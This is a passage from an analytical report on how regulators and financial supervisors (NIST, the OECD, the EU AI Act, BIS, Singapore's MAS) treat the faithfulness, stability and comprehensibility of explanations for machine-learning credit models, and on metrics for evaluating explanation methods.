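The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is more precise. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose the following principles:

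- *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- *Meaningful*: the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- *Explanation accuracy*: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output "and/or" the system's process.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

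The "meaningful" principle corresponds to comprehensibility, and "explanation accuracy" corresponds to faithfulness. Phillips and colleagues separate them because a system could satisfy the first two principles with an explanation that is understandable but false. They also distinguish explanation accuracy from the accuracy of the decision.

The "and/or" in their definition covers both sides of the dispute over whether faithfulness concerns behaviour or internal reasoning. The two lending programs always give the same score, but one first estimates the applicant's age. An explanation that leaves out age could pass as the reason for the output, but it would misdescribe how that program produces it.

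### Stable systems with unstable reasons

None of these bodies requires explanations to be stable. The OECD has a separate principle on robustness, security and safety, while ALTAI's questions on reliability and reproducibility concern the AI system rather than its explanations. The expert group defines reproducibility as how close two results are when the input and methodology are the same. A neural network that gives the refused applicant the same score every time is reproducible in this sense. But SHAP can give different main reasons for that score on each run, as Hwang and colleagues found with German loan data.

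A careful developer might reasonably treat the explanation software as part of the AI system and conclude that its output should be reproducible too. But developers could answer every question on the list without revealing that they had tested only the scores.

Phillips and colleagues discuss stability, but not as a principle. In a passage on the vulnerabilities of explanation methods, they cite a finding that small changes to an input can greatly alter many kinds of heatmap. They also review ways to measure explanation accuracy, including tests that add noise to the input and measure how much the explanation changes. These tests treat instability as a sign of inaccuracy. That is wrong for the applicant at exactly 80% utilisation, whose explanation changes because her score changes.

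### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU turned some of these aims into law with the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. It distinguishes *providers*, who develop AI systems, from *deployers*, who use them. Its strictest rules for permitted systems cover high-risk uses, including scoring people's creditworthiness. A 2026 amendment postponed these rules for credit scoring until 2 December 2027.

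Article 13 requires providers to make the system transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must also describe, where applicable, how the system can provide information relevant to explaining its output.

If a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects someone, Article 86 entitles that person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, and the EU's highest court has recognised a right to an explanation under data protection law in a case about a credit score.

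To give the explanation required by Article 86, a lender that buys its model from another company may depend on the information required by Article 13. An invented reason wouldn't satisfy Article 86, since it isn't an element of the decision. But the article doesn't specify which elements are the main ones. For the refused applicant, they are delinquency and inquiries when ranked by Shapley value, but history and utilisation when ranked by the effect of removing each factor alone.

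| Text | Faithfulness | Stability of explanations | Comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ethics guidelines | Implied | Absent | Named |
| ALTAI | Implied, but no question tests it | Absent | Named, with a survey of users |
| OECD Principle 1.3 | Implied | Absent | Named |
| NIST's four principles | Named | Discussed, but not a principle | Named |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Implied | Absent | Named, for deployers |
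| AI Act, Article 86 | Implied | Absent | Named, for people affected |

### Six properties for the AI Act

*XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI* (Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to choose an explanation method based on the Act, using six desired properties: faithfulness, robustness (resilience to small changes in the input), intuitiveness (whether lay users can understand the explanation), verifiability (whether experts can compare it with what they know), actionability (whether it suggests how to change the output or the model) and scalability (whether it can be computed for large models).

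A user of the framework chooses which properties an explanation needs from the AI system's area of use and the reader's role. The framework links the Act's eight high-risk areas to four kinds of impact, each of which points to certain properties. It also links the reader's role, as provider, deployer, auditor or subject, to a purpose, which points to further properties. Faithfulness always applies, on the grounds that an unfaithful explanation is useless at best.

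Credit falls under access to essential services, which suggests that the explanation given to the refused applicant should be verifiable and actionable. As the subject of the decision, she wants to know how to change it, which suggests that the explanation should be intuitive as well as actionable. The lender's staff want to check the decision against their expertise, so they should prioritise robustness and verifiability.

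Robustness is therefore a priority for the lender but not for the applicant, although Krutský and colleagues say that all six properties matter to some extent in every case. Leaving robustness out of the applicant's priorities seems a mistake. Their definition of it includes getting the same explanation on every run, and the applicant needs that at least as much as the lender does, because she can't plan around advice that keeps changing.

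The Act supplies the areas and roles in this framework, but Krutský and colleagues condensed the six properties from a list of 17. Twelve of those came from a review of the technical literature, and Fresz and colleagues had added the other five from legal practice. Krutský and colleagues kept only one of the five, computing time. They dropped whether people have a process for objecting to a decision, arguing that it concerns the whole system rather than the explanation method. That distinction is fair, but it leaves out the EU expert group's purpose for explaining decisions, which was to let people object to them.

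Article 86 doesn't require explanations to be actionable either, so an applicant who learns the main elements of a decision may still not know what to change. Krutský and colleagues also acknowledge that lawyers dispute whether the Act requires explanation methods at all. Their framework is best read as a proposal for what a good explanation needs in each setting, and a lender that followed it would not necessarily meet its legal duties.

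### From a stated purpose to a metric

Seth and Sankarapu infer a strong need for standardised metrics directly from Article 13. Arguments like this have three steps: a guideline states a purpose, the purpose requires explanations to have a certain property, and a metric measures that property. A provider with a good score can then claim to follow the guideline.

The guidelines give several purposes for explanations, and these don't all require the same property. Trust is a poor reason to require faithfulness, because a plausible but false explanation can also produce trust. It is a good reason only if "trust" means trust that the system deserves, which the passage in ALTAI doesn't specify.

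The right to contest a decision is a much better basis. To dispute an error in her file, the applicant needs reasons that she can understand and that are true of the model, since a false reason would send her to the wrong entry. She also needs to get the same reasons if she asks twice. They don't need to match the reasons given to an applicant with a nearly identical file, because the model may treat the two files differently. The right to contest therefore supports faithfulness, comprehensibility and stability across repeated requests, and the guidelines could have named all three.

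The step from property to metric is the weakest. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are both accepted measures of faithfulness, but neither may rank the explanation an applicant needs first. Suppose the applicant's bank reported her card limit as a tenth of its real value, which made her utilisation look high. With the correct limit she would score 5.5, and she would get the loan because the lender refuses only scores above 6. Among explanations that name two factors, delinquency and inquiries has the best sufficiency score, but it gives her no reason to check her card limit. History and utilisation is the most useful pair for finding a single decisive error, because correcting either would reverse the decision, but it has the worst comprehensiveness score of the six pairs.

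One problem is that "contest" is still too vague a purpose. If a regulator specified that an explanation should help people find single errors that changed the outcome, a suitable metric would be the share of decisive entries that the explanation names. An explanation naming history and utilisation, the two decisive entries, would score 2 out of 2. One naming history and delinquency would score 1 out of 2, and one naming delinquency and inquiries would score 0. Someone who suspects that the lender uses her postcode would need a different test, because a list of two main reasons could omit the postcode even if the model used it.

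### Should the wording stay open?

Phillips and colleagues allow different metrics because readers and situations differ. Their example is a tornado warning, which doesn't explain why forecasters expect a tornado but is short enough for people to act on quickly. A developer debugging the forecasting system would need far more detail. Digital Policy Alert's *Operationalising the OECD AI Principle 1.3* finds that governments have chosen different requirements to address the same transparency concerns, which would have been harder if the OECD had prescribed a formula.

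The research is also too unsettled for lawmakers to mandate a single metric. ROAR, which removes features and retrains the model, looked like a major improvement in 2018. If a legislature had mandated it then, regulators might now be favoring methods that score well because their heatmaps are blurry.

But open wording lets a provider choose a metric it passes. A lender that explains its refusals with Shapley values could report a faithfulness correlation of 0.95 on the refused applicant's file, calculated by removing three factors at a time. It need not mention that the same explanation scores −0.75 when one factor is removed at a time. Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the first would conclude that the explanation was faithful. Seth and Sankarapu warn of this kind of adjustment to evaluation settings and want metrics that are harder to manipulate.

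A provider can also make an explanation method produce false explanations. Phillips and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues that exploits the altered inputs LIME uses to query a model. A dishonest lender could score real applicants by postcode, but detect LIME's artificial applications and score those with a harmless formula, which LIME would then describe. The false explanation could also score well on any faithfulness metric that relies on similar artificial applications.

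A compulsory metric wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because providers could tune their explanations to it. If regulators measured infidelity by removing one factor at a time, an explanation that listed the effect of each single removal would get a perfect score, however badly it predicted the effect of larger changes.

A better compromise is for regulators to specify an explanation's purpose and intended reader, and to let providers propose the metric. Providers would have to state the metric's settings before seeing the results, and an independent auditor would repeat the test with other reasonable settings. ALTAI already includes a question about whether independent third parties can audit the system, but it is a voluntary self-assessment by developers. Financial supervisors can more easily insist on such checks because they can examine a lender's models and records.

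## What financial supervisors ask of explanations

A bank supervisor can inspect a lender's model, its training data and the bank's own test results, and can object to how the bank uses the model. Supervisors had rules for models well before the current wave of AI. In its September 2025 paper on explanations, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) reviewed six sets of these rules, from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. The rules cover *model risk management*, meaning a financial firm's controls over the harm that wrong or misused models can do. Only a couple of them mention explainability by name, but most require things that a bank can hardly provide without it.

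### Why supervisors want reasons

Before a bank relies on a model, people who did not build it are supposed to check whether its design makes sense. Supervisors call this *conceptual soundness*, and a record of accurate predictions doesn't establish it. Suppose a lender trains a model on loans from years of low interest rates, and the model learns to treat large variable-rate debts as harmless. Testing it on loans from the same years wouldn't reveal the problem. An explanation showing that the model gives these debts little weight would give a validator reason to object before rates rise. According to BIS, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) raises a similar concern in its 2025 paper on AI, warning that a model nobody can explain may underprice an insurer's risks for some time before anyone notices.

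Supervisors also set how much capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) a bank must hold. Some banks use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default. Lower estimates mean less capital, so a bank benefits, at least for a while, from a model that underestimates the risk. In 2001 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, warned that a "black box" that bank staff don't understand gives no confidence in such estimates. The Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has since used machine learning to calculate its capital for credit risk.

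The third concern is customers. A model can discriminate unlawfully without anyone at the firm intending it, and this is harder to spot when the model is complex. But BIS notes that the rules on model risk mostly concern the firm itself and don't explicitly cover what it owes the people its models affect. Singapore dealt with this separately, in its principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT). Under these, firms should give customers a way to ask about a decision made with AI, appeal against it and have someone review it.

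### Five limitations and the three criteria

BIS lists five limitations of explanation methods such as SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations. They are restated below in this report's terms, with examples based on the refused applicant.

| Limitation | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | Faithfulness | The explanation blames her postcode, which the model ignores |
| Instability | Stability | A rounding error in her file changes the main reason |
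| Failure to generalise | Faithfulness over a wider range of cases | Delinquency is her main reason, but the lender also refuses people who have none |
| No ground truth | Measurement of faithfulness | Two metrics rank the same explanations in opposite orders |
| Misleading plausibility | Faithfulness, with the failure hidden | "Recent delinquency" sounds right whether or not it counted |

Four of the five limitations are about faithfulness. Comprehensibility has no row of its own, so an explanation could avoid all five limitations and still be incomprehensible to the person who receives it. The BIS paper discusses the audience elsewhere. The stability row covers small changes to the input, but not cases where the lender reruns the method on the same file or retrains the model.

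The row on ground truth combines two problems. One is the lack of a known correct explanation to check against. The other, which is how BIS describes the issue, is the lack of universally accepted metrics for whether an explanation is correct or complete. These are separate problems, since metrics disagree even about the refused applicant's model, which is fully known.

### Faithfulness, by way of conceptual soundness

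Financial supervisors ask for evidence that a model is sound, and explanations are one way to provide it. They seldom ask explicitly for an explanation that is faithful to the model.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a letter dated 17 April 2026, announced that three US bank regulators had replaced their main guidance on models, SR 11-7 (2011). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, mentions explanations once, briefly. Validators may examine the underlying theory of some models, but for others "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical. The regulators don't define these measures, name a metric or say what result would be good enough.

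A bank could therefore compare its model with others instead of using explanations, but the comparison can miss differences that explanations would reveal. The two formulas from the discussion of retraining, $4hu + 3d + 2.5q$ and $4hu + 2.5d + 3q$, give every past applicant the same score, because delinquencies and recent inquiries always occurred together in the lender's data. If a recession makes many people miss payments without applying for new credit, someone with a delinquency and no inquiries will score 3 under one formula and 2.5 under the other. That gap multiplies the odds of default by about 1.65, so a borrower with a 2% risk under one model has a risk of about 3.3% under the other. Across a loan book, this could noticeably change the capital the bank needs. Comparing the two models' outputs on past loans wouldn't reveal the problem, but exact Shapley values would show that the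 models divide the points differently. The bank still wouldn't know which formula is right, but it would know that its data can't determine this.

An older US text was more demanding. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators, published a handbook in 2021 to go with the previous guidance. According to BIS, when a model's soundness was hard to evaluate, the OCC wanted someone to determine whether the level of explainability was appropriate for the model's use. This required an assessment but left much of it to judgement.

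The IAIS suggests that insurers could make the use of a complex AI system conditional on also running explanation tools such as Shapley values or LIME, while recognising the tools' limits. If the risk is high or the tools fall short, insurers could choose a simpler model. But installing SHAP is much easier than checking whether its output answers the question at hand well. An insurer that only had to show that the software was running could do so without ever testing faithfulness.

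European capital rules require a model's estimates to be "plausible and intuitive", as De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, and the Dutch markets authority pointed out in 2024. They also noted that AI can produce unintuitive results that turn out to be better estimates than a traditional model's. The requirement is a test of plausibility, and applying it strictly can do harm. A validator who expects every input to have an obvious link with default would reject a suppressor variable, which lacks such a link but improves the model's predictions. Developers who expect such a validator also have an incentive to choose whichever explanation method gives the most conventional reasons.

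The test still has some use, because a surprising result is a good reason to investigate. If past delinquencies raise a borrower's score, for example, someone has probably miscoded a column. But only the investigation can give a reason to reject the model.

Many firms buy their models, and the seller may keep the code secret. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. Supervisors differ widely on what they expect of firms in this position. Japan's Financial Services Agency accepts that validators may have to work from the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates says that if a firm doesn't fully understand a bought model, the model isn't fit for purpose. The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators take a middle position.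 They acknowledge that a bank may never see the code, but consider it sound practice to understand the model's design, data and performance.

A bank can test explanations even when the model's code is secret, if its contract allows enough queries. Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity require only the model's scores for altered files. However, these tests can't show how the model arrives at its scores.

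### Stability of the score and of the reasons

BIS recommends frequent "stability/repeatability testing" for complex models that a bank can't fully explain, some of it by outside parties, to check whether the model's outputs remain consistent under varying conditions. Where a firm has to justify decisions to clients, investors or FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, FINMA has also looked at what drives the application and how it behaves under different conditions, to judge whether the results are plausible and robust. Both approaches assess the model's results, and BIS describes no authority that asks for the reasons behind those results to stay the same.

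A dispute in Singapore shows what such a demand might involve. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, published draft guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. According to *Singapore*, a summary of the draft by the law firm Baker McKenzie, MAS would expect firms to document how they develop AI so that others can reproduce and audit it. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association of about 150 banks, asset managers and other firms in Asia, replied that reproducing "results" isn't realistic for traditional machine learning, let alone for models that update continuously. It wanted MAS to focus on processes and on whether the methodology is auditable.

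ASIFMA's objection is fair for training, since running the same training twice can give slightly different models. A model that changes every day also can't be recovered unless the bank saves each version. But the objection is too broad for a lender that scores applicants with a fixed model. If the lender keeps the version it used and the applicant's file, it can recompute her 9.5 whenever she or a supervisor asks. To recompute her reasons, it must also keep the random seed and either the reference profile or the sample of other people's records that SHAP used in its place.

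An exact replay proves only that the lender keeps good records. A bank could have exactly replayed each of the SHAP runs that gave Hwang and colleagues different main reasons. An examiner who wants to know whether a reason depended on chance should ask for a few more runs with other seeds. This takes little extra work, and it would distinguish a lender with unstable reasons from one that has lost its records, two problems with different remedies.

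### Whose understanding counts

The authorities define explainability with different readers in mind. The OCC defined it in 2021 as the extent to which bank personnel reasonably understand an AI system's processes and outcomes. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, describes it as how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. In the 2023 draft of its guideline E-23, Canada's supervisor expected validators to make sure that "relevant stakeholders" could understand the model. In the United Arab Emirates, the method has to be clear to all stakeholders.

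BIS observes that most requirements don't distinguish between audiences, which makes them hard to test. The same document can't easily serve a validator who needs every term of an 800-feature model and a director who has ten minutes to read it. The PRA's non-technical standard suits the director, but applying it to the validator's file would remove the details the validator needs to check. The IAIS handles this better by saying that auditors and supervisors need fuller technical information than policyholders do.

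Many of the rules also call for a bank's directors to understand its models well enough to challenge them. This may be hard to meet, since even data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues misread the charts made for them. BIS cites a theory that people can follow only about seven rules at once. The four-condition rule for the refused applicant's lender is within that limit, but a model built from hundreds of decision trees far exceeds it. BIS adds that supervisors will have to train their staff to understand the explanations firms submit.

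BIS borrows from Singapore's general AI framework the idea that a counterfactual explanation may work better for consumers than a technical one. For example, a bank could tell a customer that it would have approved the mortgage if their average debt had been 15% lower. The IAIS gives insurers a sample explanation based on SHAP, in which driving history has a 40% impact on a customer's premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%.

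The insurance sentence is easy to read but also easy to misread. SHAP divides the difference between this customer's premium and a reference premium. If she pays £600 and the reference is £500, a 40% share of the difference is £40, but she could reasonably take it to mean 40% of her bill, or £240. The percentages also inherit the choice of reference. The refused applicant's shares are:

| Factor | Share, problem-free reference | Share, reference with high utilisation |
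|---|---|---|
| Short history | 21% | 42% |
| High utilisation | 21% | 0% |
| Delinquency | 32% | 32% |
| Inquiries | 26% | 26% |

A letter based on either column would sound equally clear, but a customer who read the letter based on the second would see no point in paying down her credit cards. An insurer or lender could test whether people draw the right conclusion by showing the letter to a few dozen customers and asking what would happen if one factor changed. BIS describes no requirement to run such a test.

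ASIFMA, which represents financial firms, asked MAS for flexibility in how its members explain models, but for clearer guidance on what they must tell customers, including whether they must mention particular features and what form a complaints channel should take.

### More explanation for riskier models

Explainability is a matter of degree, according to BIS, so a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may be told "yes, to a certain extent". How much explainability is enough depends on how the model is used. BIS therefore proposes that supervisors require more explainability from riskier models, using the risk ratings that banks already give them. The strictest requirements would apply where firms have to justify decisions to customers or regulators, or where a wrong output could have serious consequences. A lender, for example, would have to explain its credit model in depth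 but could leave its internal mail-sorting software largely unexplained.

Complexity is one factor that raises a model's risk rating, and the PRA treats a lack of explainability as a source of complexity. Supervisors therefore ask for the most explanation from the models that are hardest to explain, which BIS calls somewhat ironic. This may be less odd than it seems, since a model with only three rules can be explained without much of a procedure.

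Singapore's draft followed the same approach. Firms would rate each use of AI on at least its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it, then decide how much explainability it needs. ASIFMA objected to complexity as a main factor, because a simple model can seriously harm clients while a complicated internal tool does them no harm. That is true, but the impact rating already covers it. Complexity measures the risk that the firm will miss a fault when it reads the model.

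ASIFMA also saw a global trend away from treating complexity as a core factor. The US guidance, published less than three months later, only partly supports this. The Federal Reserve and the other regulators define a model's *materiality* by its purpose and by how much business depends on it, not by its complexity. But they say that a model's inherent risk rises with its complexity.

MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that firms may tailor their approach to their own risks. MAS had first proposed a 12-month transition, and ASIFMA had asked it to consider a longer or phased one. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that firms should now meet Sections 3 and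 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. According to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the earlier date applies to oversight and risk management systems, and the later one to life cycle controls and capability. The draft had placed explainability among the life cycle controls. It makes sense for these to come later, because a firm can't decide how much explanation a model needs before it has found the model and rated its risk.

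Singapore's guidelines cover generative AI and AI agents, while US regulators leave both out of their guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving" and tell banks to rely on their own governance. The US guidance is also aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it isn't enforceable. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

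**Metrics and thresholds.** The US regulators name no metric or minimum score for explanations, and neither appears in BIS's account of the other authorities or in Baker McKenzie's summary of Singapore's draft. The IAIS comes closest by naming SHAP and LIME, but these are explanation methods that themselves need testing. BIS suggests that supervisors require firms to set their own acceptable standards of explainability for each relevant use. This is reasonable while the research is unsettled, but it lets a lender pick a metric and settings that make its explanations look good, unless someone at the supervisor knows to ask for others.

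### When the better model is harder to explain

The European Banking Authority, which helps write the EU's banking rules, acknowledged in a 2023 report on machine learning in capital models that more complex models may perform better but be harder to understand. As a first step, it recommends that banks avoid unnecessary complexity. To check whether added complexity is justified, the Bank for International Settlements suggests requiring developers who choose a complex model to show how much it improves on simpler ones in scenarios with substantially different inputs.

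That would at least replace an assumption with a measurement. Rudin denies that the trade-off usually exists for data like credit files. Canada's supervisor, in a 2023 report with the Global Risk Institute, also doubted that complex models always predict better. If the simpler model predicts as well, the bank should use it, since it loses no accuracy by doing so.

The harder case is a complex model that really is better. BIS would let banks use some models that don't fully meet the standard of explainability, on these conditions:

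- The model's performance is unambiguously and significantly better than that of simpler, traditional models.
- It misses the standard by only a limited amount, given the risk of its use.
- The bank adds safeguards, such as repeatability tests, monitoring of outputs, tighter control of data and human oversight.
- Automatic "circuit breakers" can halt the model in extreme situations, and for uses with serious consequences the bank is ready to withdraw it quickly.

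The argument for this is that a ban also harms people. If a complex model separates good borrowers from bad ones more accurately, a lender forced to use a simpler one will refuse some people who would have repaid and lend to others who will default. The BIS adds that better models could help banks and insurers manage their risks, and that very strict demands could hold back useful innovation. ASIFMA also argues that checks on outputs, such as comparing past predictions with what happened, may be appropriate in some cases.

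These checks are most informative about conditions like those of the past, but supervisors want explanations partly because conditions change. Suppose a complex model saves a bank £2 million a year compared with a readable one, but has some chance each year of failing in a way that validators would have caught in the readable model, at a cost of £30 million. The complex model is worth having if that chance is 5%, which makes the expected loss £1.5 million a year, but not if it is 10%, which makes it £3 million. Past performance can establish the £2 million saving quite precisely, but it gives little indication of whether the chance of failure is 5% or 10%, and the bank lacks an explanation good enough to narrow that down. Testing with very different inputs, as BIS suggests, helps only if someone thinks of the right inputs.

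A more basic problem is that a supervisor can't judge whether the shortfall is limited without a way to measure explainability, and BIS's own list of limitations includes the lack of an accepted measure. A bank might offer SHAP charts instead. They are easy to produce, and once they are in the validation file they can look like assurance even if nobody has tested them.

BIS proposes using a combination of methods, since one may not give every reader enough information. This helps if the methods are suited to different questions, as Shapley values and counterfactual explanations are. But agreement among them would be weak evidence of faithfulness, as the experiment by Xie and Al-Moubayed showed. Human oversight is also an uncertain safeguard because it depends on people noticing errors. In the apartment experiments, seeing the formula made people worse at correcting an error.

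A strict rule, such as the United Arab Emirates' position on bought models, avoids these problems. It is easy to state and hard to evade with a few charts. Read literally, though, a requirement for full understanding would exclude almost every large neural network, including some whose errors would cost little and be easy to reverse. It seems more sensible to be strict where a mistake is costly and slow to appear, as with a thirty-year mortgage, and lenient where outcomes arrive within days and the firm can correct the model quickly, as with card fraud, although a customer who is wrongly blocked still deserves a reason.

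For capital models, BIS offers a compromise that doesn't rely on explanations. Supervisors could restrict complex models to certain risks and exposures, or apply a tougher *output floor*. This floor limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement below the standard rules' figure. Under Basel III, the floor is 72.5% of that figure when fully phased in, and applies to the bank's total. Suppose, for simplicity, that it applied to a single portfolio that counts as £100 million of risk under the standard rules and £60 million under the bank's AI model. The bank would have to hold capital against £72.5 million, or £90 million under a tougher floor of 90%.

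If the portfolio's true risk is £80 million, the tougher floor protects the bank and the Basel one leaves it short of capital. If the model's £60 million estimate is right, the tougher floor makes the bank hold 50% more capital than the risk requires. It also removes most of the reward for building a better model, and BIS allowed such models in order to offer that reward. Because the floor works the same way whether the model's explanations are excellent or worthless, it is a sensible precaution for a supervisor who can't tell which they are. But it protects only the bank's solvency, and the reasons given to the refused applicant can still be wrong.

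## How to combine the criteria in one evaluation

A lender choosing between explanation methods will rarely find one that does best on faithfulness, stability and comprehensibility at once, so it needs a rule for what to do when the criteria conflict.

Designing an evaluation that combines the criteria takes six decisions: who will read the explanation and why, which criteria count, which metrics measure them, which methods to compare, how to combine the scores, and what to report. Existing frameworks help a lot with choosing criteria and metrics but very little with combining the scores. The rule for combining them can determine which method ranks first, even when everyone agrees on the individual scores.

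### The reader and the task

People's priorities depend on what they want an explanation for. Liao and colleagues asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 people who own financial assets to rate 12 criteria from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). Each expert considered one of five applications, such as loan decisions or medical diagnosis, and the asset owners considered a system that gives investment advice. Everyone rated the criteria separately for each use of an explanation. These are the average ratings for five of the six uses:

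| Use of the explanation | Faithfulness | Stability | Comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving the model (experts only) | 4.61 | 4.27 | 3.94 |
| Learning what the system can and can't do | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.24 |
| Making a decision with the system's help | 4.22 | 3.88 | 4.07 |
| Learning about the subject | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.19 |
| Auditing the model | 4.66 | 3.97 | 3.60 |

Faithfulness had the highest average rating across all uses. Comprehensibility came joint first for learning what a system can do but seventh of the 12 for auditing. Among the experts, the type of application made no significant difference. Participants also gave high ratings to two properties outside the three criteria: whether an explanation describes its own limits, and whether it shows how certain the model is.

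Turning these ratings into weights achieves little. Dividing each rating by its row's total gives faithfulness, stability and comprehensibility weights of 38%, 32% and 29% for auditing, and 33%, 33% and 34% for learning what the system can do. The weights can't differ much when most ratings are close to 4. A weight also represents how much stability someone would give up for a little more faithfulness, which importance ratings don't measure.

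Liao and colleagues left out contesting a decision, so none of the six uses matches the refused applicant's either. A lender would have to ask applicants themselves or, better, test which explanations help them find an error in their file.

### Choosing the criteria

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) has one of the longest lists of criteria, with twelve properties drawn from earlier writing on what makes a good explanation. The last column below gives the nearest of the three criteria to each property, or plausibility where that fits better.

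| Property | Question | Nearest criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Is the explanation true of the model? | Faithfulness |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour does it cover? | Faithfulness |
| Consistency | Do identical inputs get identical explanations? | Stability |
| Continuity | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? | Stability |
| Contrastivity | Does it explain why this happened and not something else? | None |
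| Covariate complexity | Do the features it names mean something to people? | Comprehensibility |
| Compactness | Is it short? | Comprehensibility |
| Composition | Is its format clear? | Comprehensibility |
| Confidence | Does it convey how certain the model or the explanation is? | None |
| Context | Does it suit the user's needs? | Comprehensibility |
| Coherence | Does it agree with what the user already believes? | Plausibility |
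| Controllability | Can the user correct it or interact with it? | None |

Nauta and colleagues used the list to sort 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. About 180 of them measured at least one property, but 73 of those measured only one, often coherence. A researcher could therefore report a good score after testing only whether explanations looked right. Nauta and colleagues recommend choosing several tests that together cover as many of the twelve properties as possible.

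In practice, evaluations tend to use only the criteria that a program can compute. *EXCODER* (2026), a study of explanations for time series classifiers, takes its evaluation from Nauta and colleagues and covers properties including correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity and coherence. It assesses even coherence without human participants, by checking whether different explanation methods agree. But the methods may all agree on an explanation that users find implausible.

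*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications that propose metrics and sorts the metrics into 41 groups. It uses seven criteria: fidelity, continuity, consistency, parsimony (brevity), plausibility, coverage (whether the method can explain every case) and efficiency. Unlike several earlier frameworks, it doesn't require separately trained models to share an explanation, because models can reach the same prediction by different reasoning.

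Dembinsky and colleagues merge Nauta's correctness and completeness into fidelity, arguing that an explanation misrepresents the model if it leaves out key features or includes irrelevant ones. This is too strict for some purposes. A lender that merged the two properties would mark down "Lower utilisation would have got you the loan" for leaving out features the refused applicant doesn't need to know about.

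The seven criteria also leave out context, composition and controllability, which are hard to measure without people. Omitting them is reasonable for a review of formulas, but it means using brevity as a proxy for most of comprehensibility. Dembinsky and colleagues accept that automatic scores can't replace asking people whether an explanation is accessible and helpful.

Some frameworks for lenders are less complete. *Explainable AI for financial risk management* (2024) tells financial firms to set priorities, govern their models, choose techniques and evaluate their explanations. In *Unlocking the Black Box*, Ye and Chen (2025) propose five dimensions for credit models: inherent interpretability, global explanations, local explanations, consistency across similar cases, and complexity. They omit faithfulness, so a lender could do well on all five while giving reasons unrelated to its model.

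Ye and Chen suggest giving local explanations more weight for credit applications, which makes sense for refused applicants, but they provide no formula for scoring any dimension. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network on data from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lender, and conclude that SHAP and LIME can make complex models as explainable as simple ones. But they did not measure the explanations' stability or fidelity, so their study shows that these methods can produce explanations for a neural network without showing that the explanations are good.

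### Choosing the metrics

Software makes some criteria much easier to measure than others. Quantus, a toolkit by Hedström and colleagues, offers 27 metrics. Nine measure faithfulness, four measure robustness to small input changes and three measure complexity. Six check whether a heatmap highlights an expected region, three test formal properties, and two randomise the model or its outputs. OpenXAI focuses on faithfulness and stability. An evaluation that relies only on these toolkits will not measure whether an applicant understands why she was refused.

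Averaging all the available metrics can also weight the criteria unintentionally. Dembinsky and colleagues found 18 metric groups aimed directly at fidelity but only two for consistency. An evaluator who averaged them all would give fidelity nine times the weight of consistency, merely because researchers have invented more ways to measure it. Some tests also count toward several properties. Nauta and colleagues list the deletion curve under correctness, completeness and compactness, so a framework that scores all three could count the same result three times. It is safer to settle on one score for each criterion before combining them.

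Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, used Quantus to compare three explanation methods on 32 datasets. The methods were LIME, Kernel SHAP (a sampling-based version of SHAP that works on any model) and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average and records the change in the output. They applied these methods to predictions from logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost. The table shows average results for models with an F1 score of 90% to 95%, on cases that all three models got right.

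| Metric | Better | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate (−1 to 1) | Higher | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Selectivity (0 to 1) | Lower | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Average change in explanation after small input changes | Lower | 0.18 | 1.36 | 0.64 |
| Largest change in explanation after small input changes | Lower | 0.17 | 2.59 | 3.53 |
| Entropy of the attributions | Lower | 3.57 | 3.82 | 2.07 |

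LIME was the steadiest method in the study as a whole, but its faithfulness was low. Pereira and colleagues consider it unreliable at the settings they used, which included a very narrow kernel. A lender that had measured only stability would have chosen it. (LIME's largest change is slightly below its average change, which is impossible if both metrics used the same altered inputs and the same measure of distance, so small gaps in this table mean little.)

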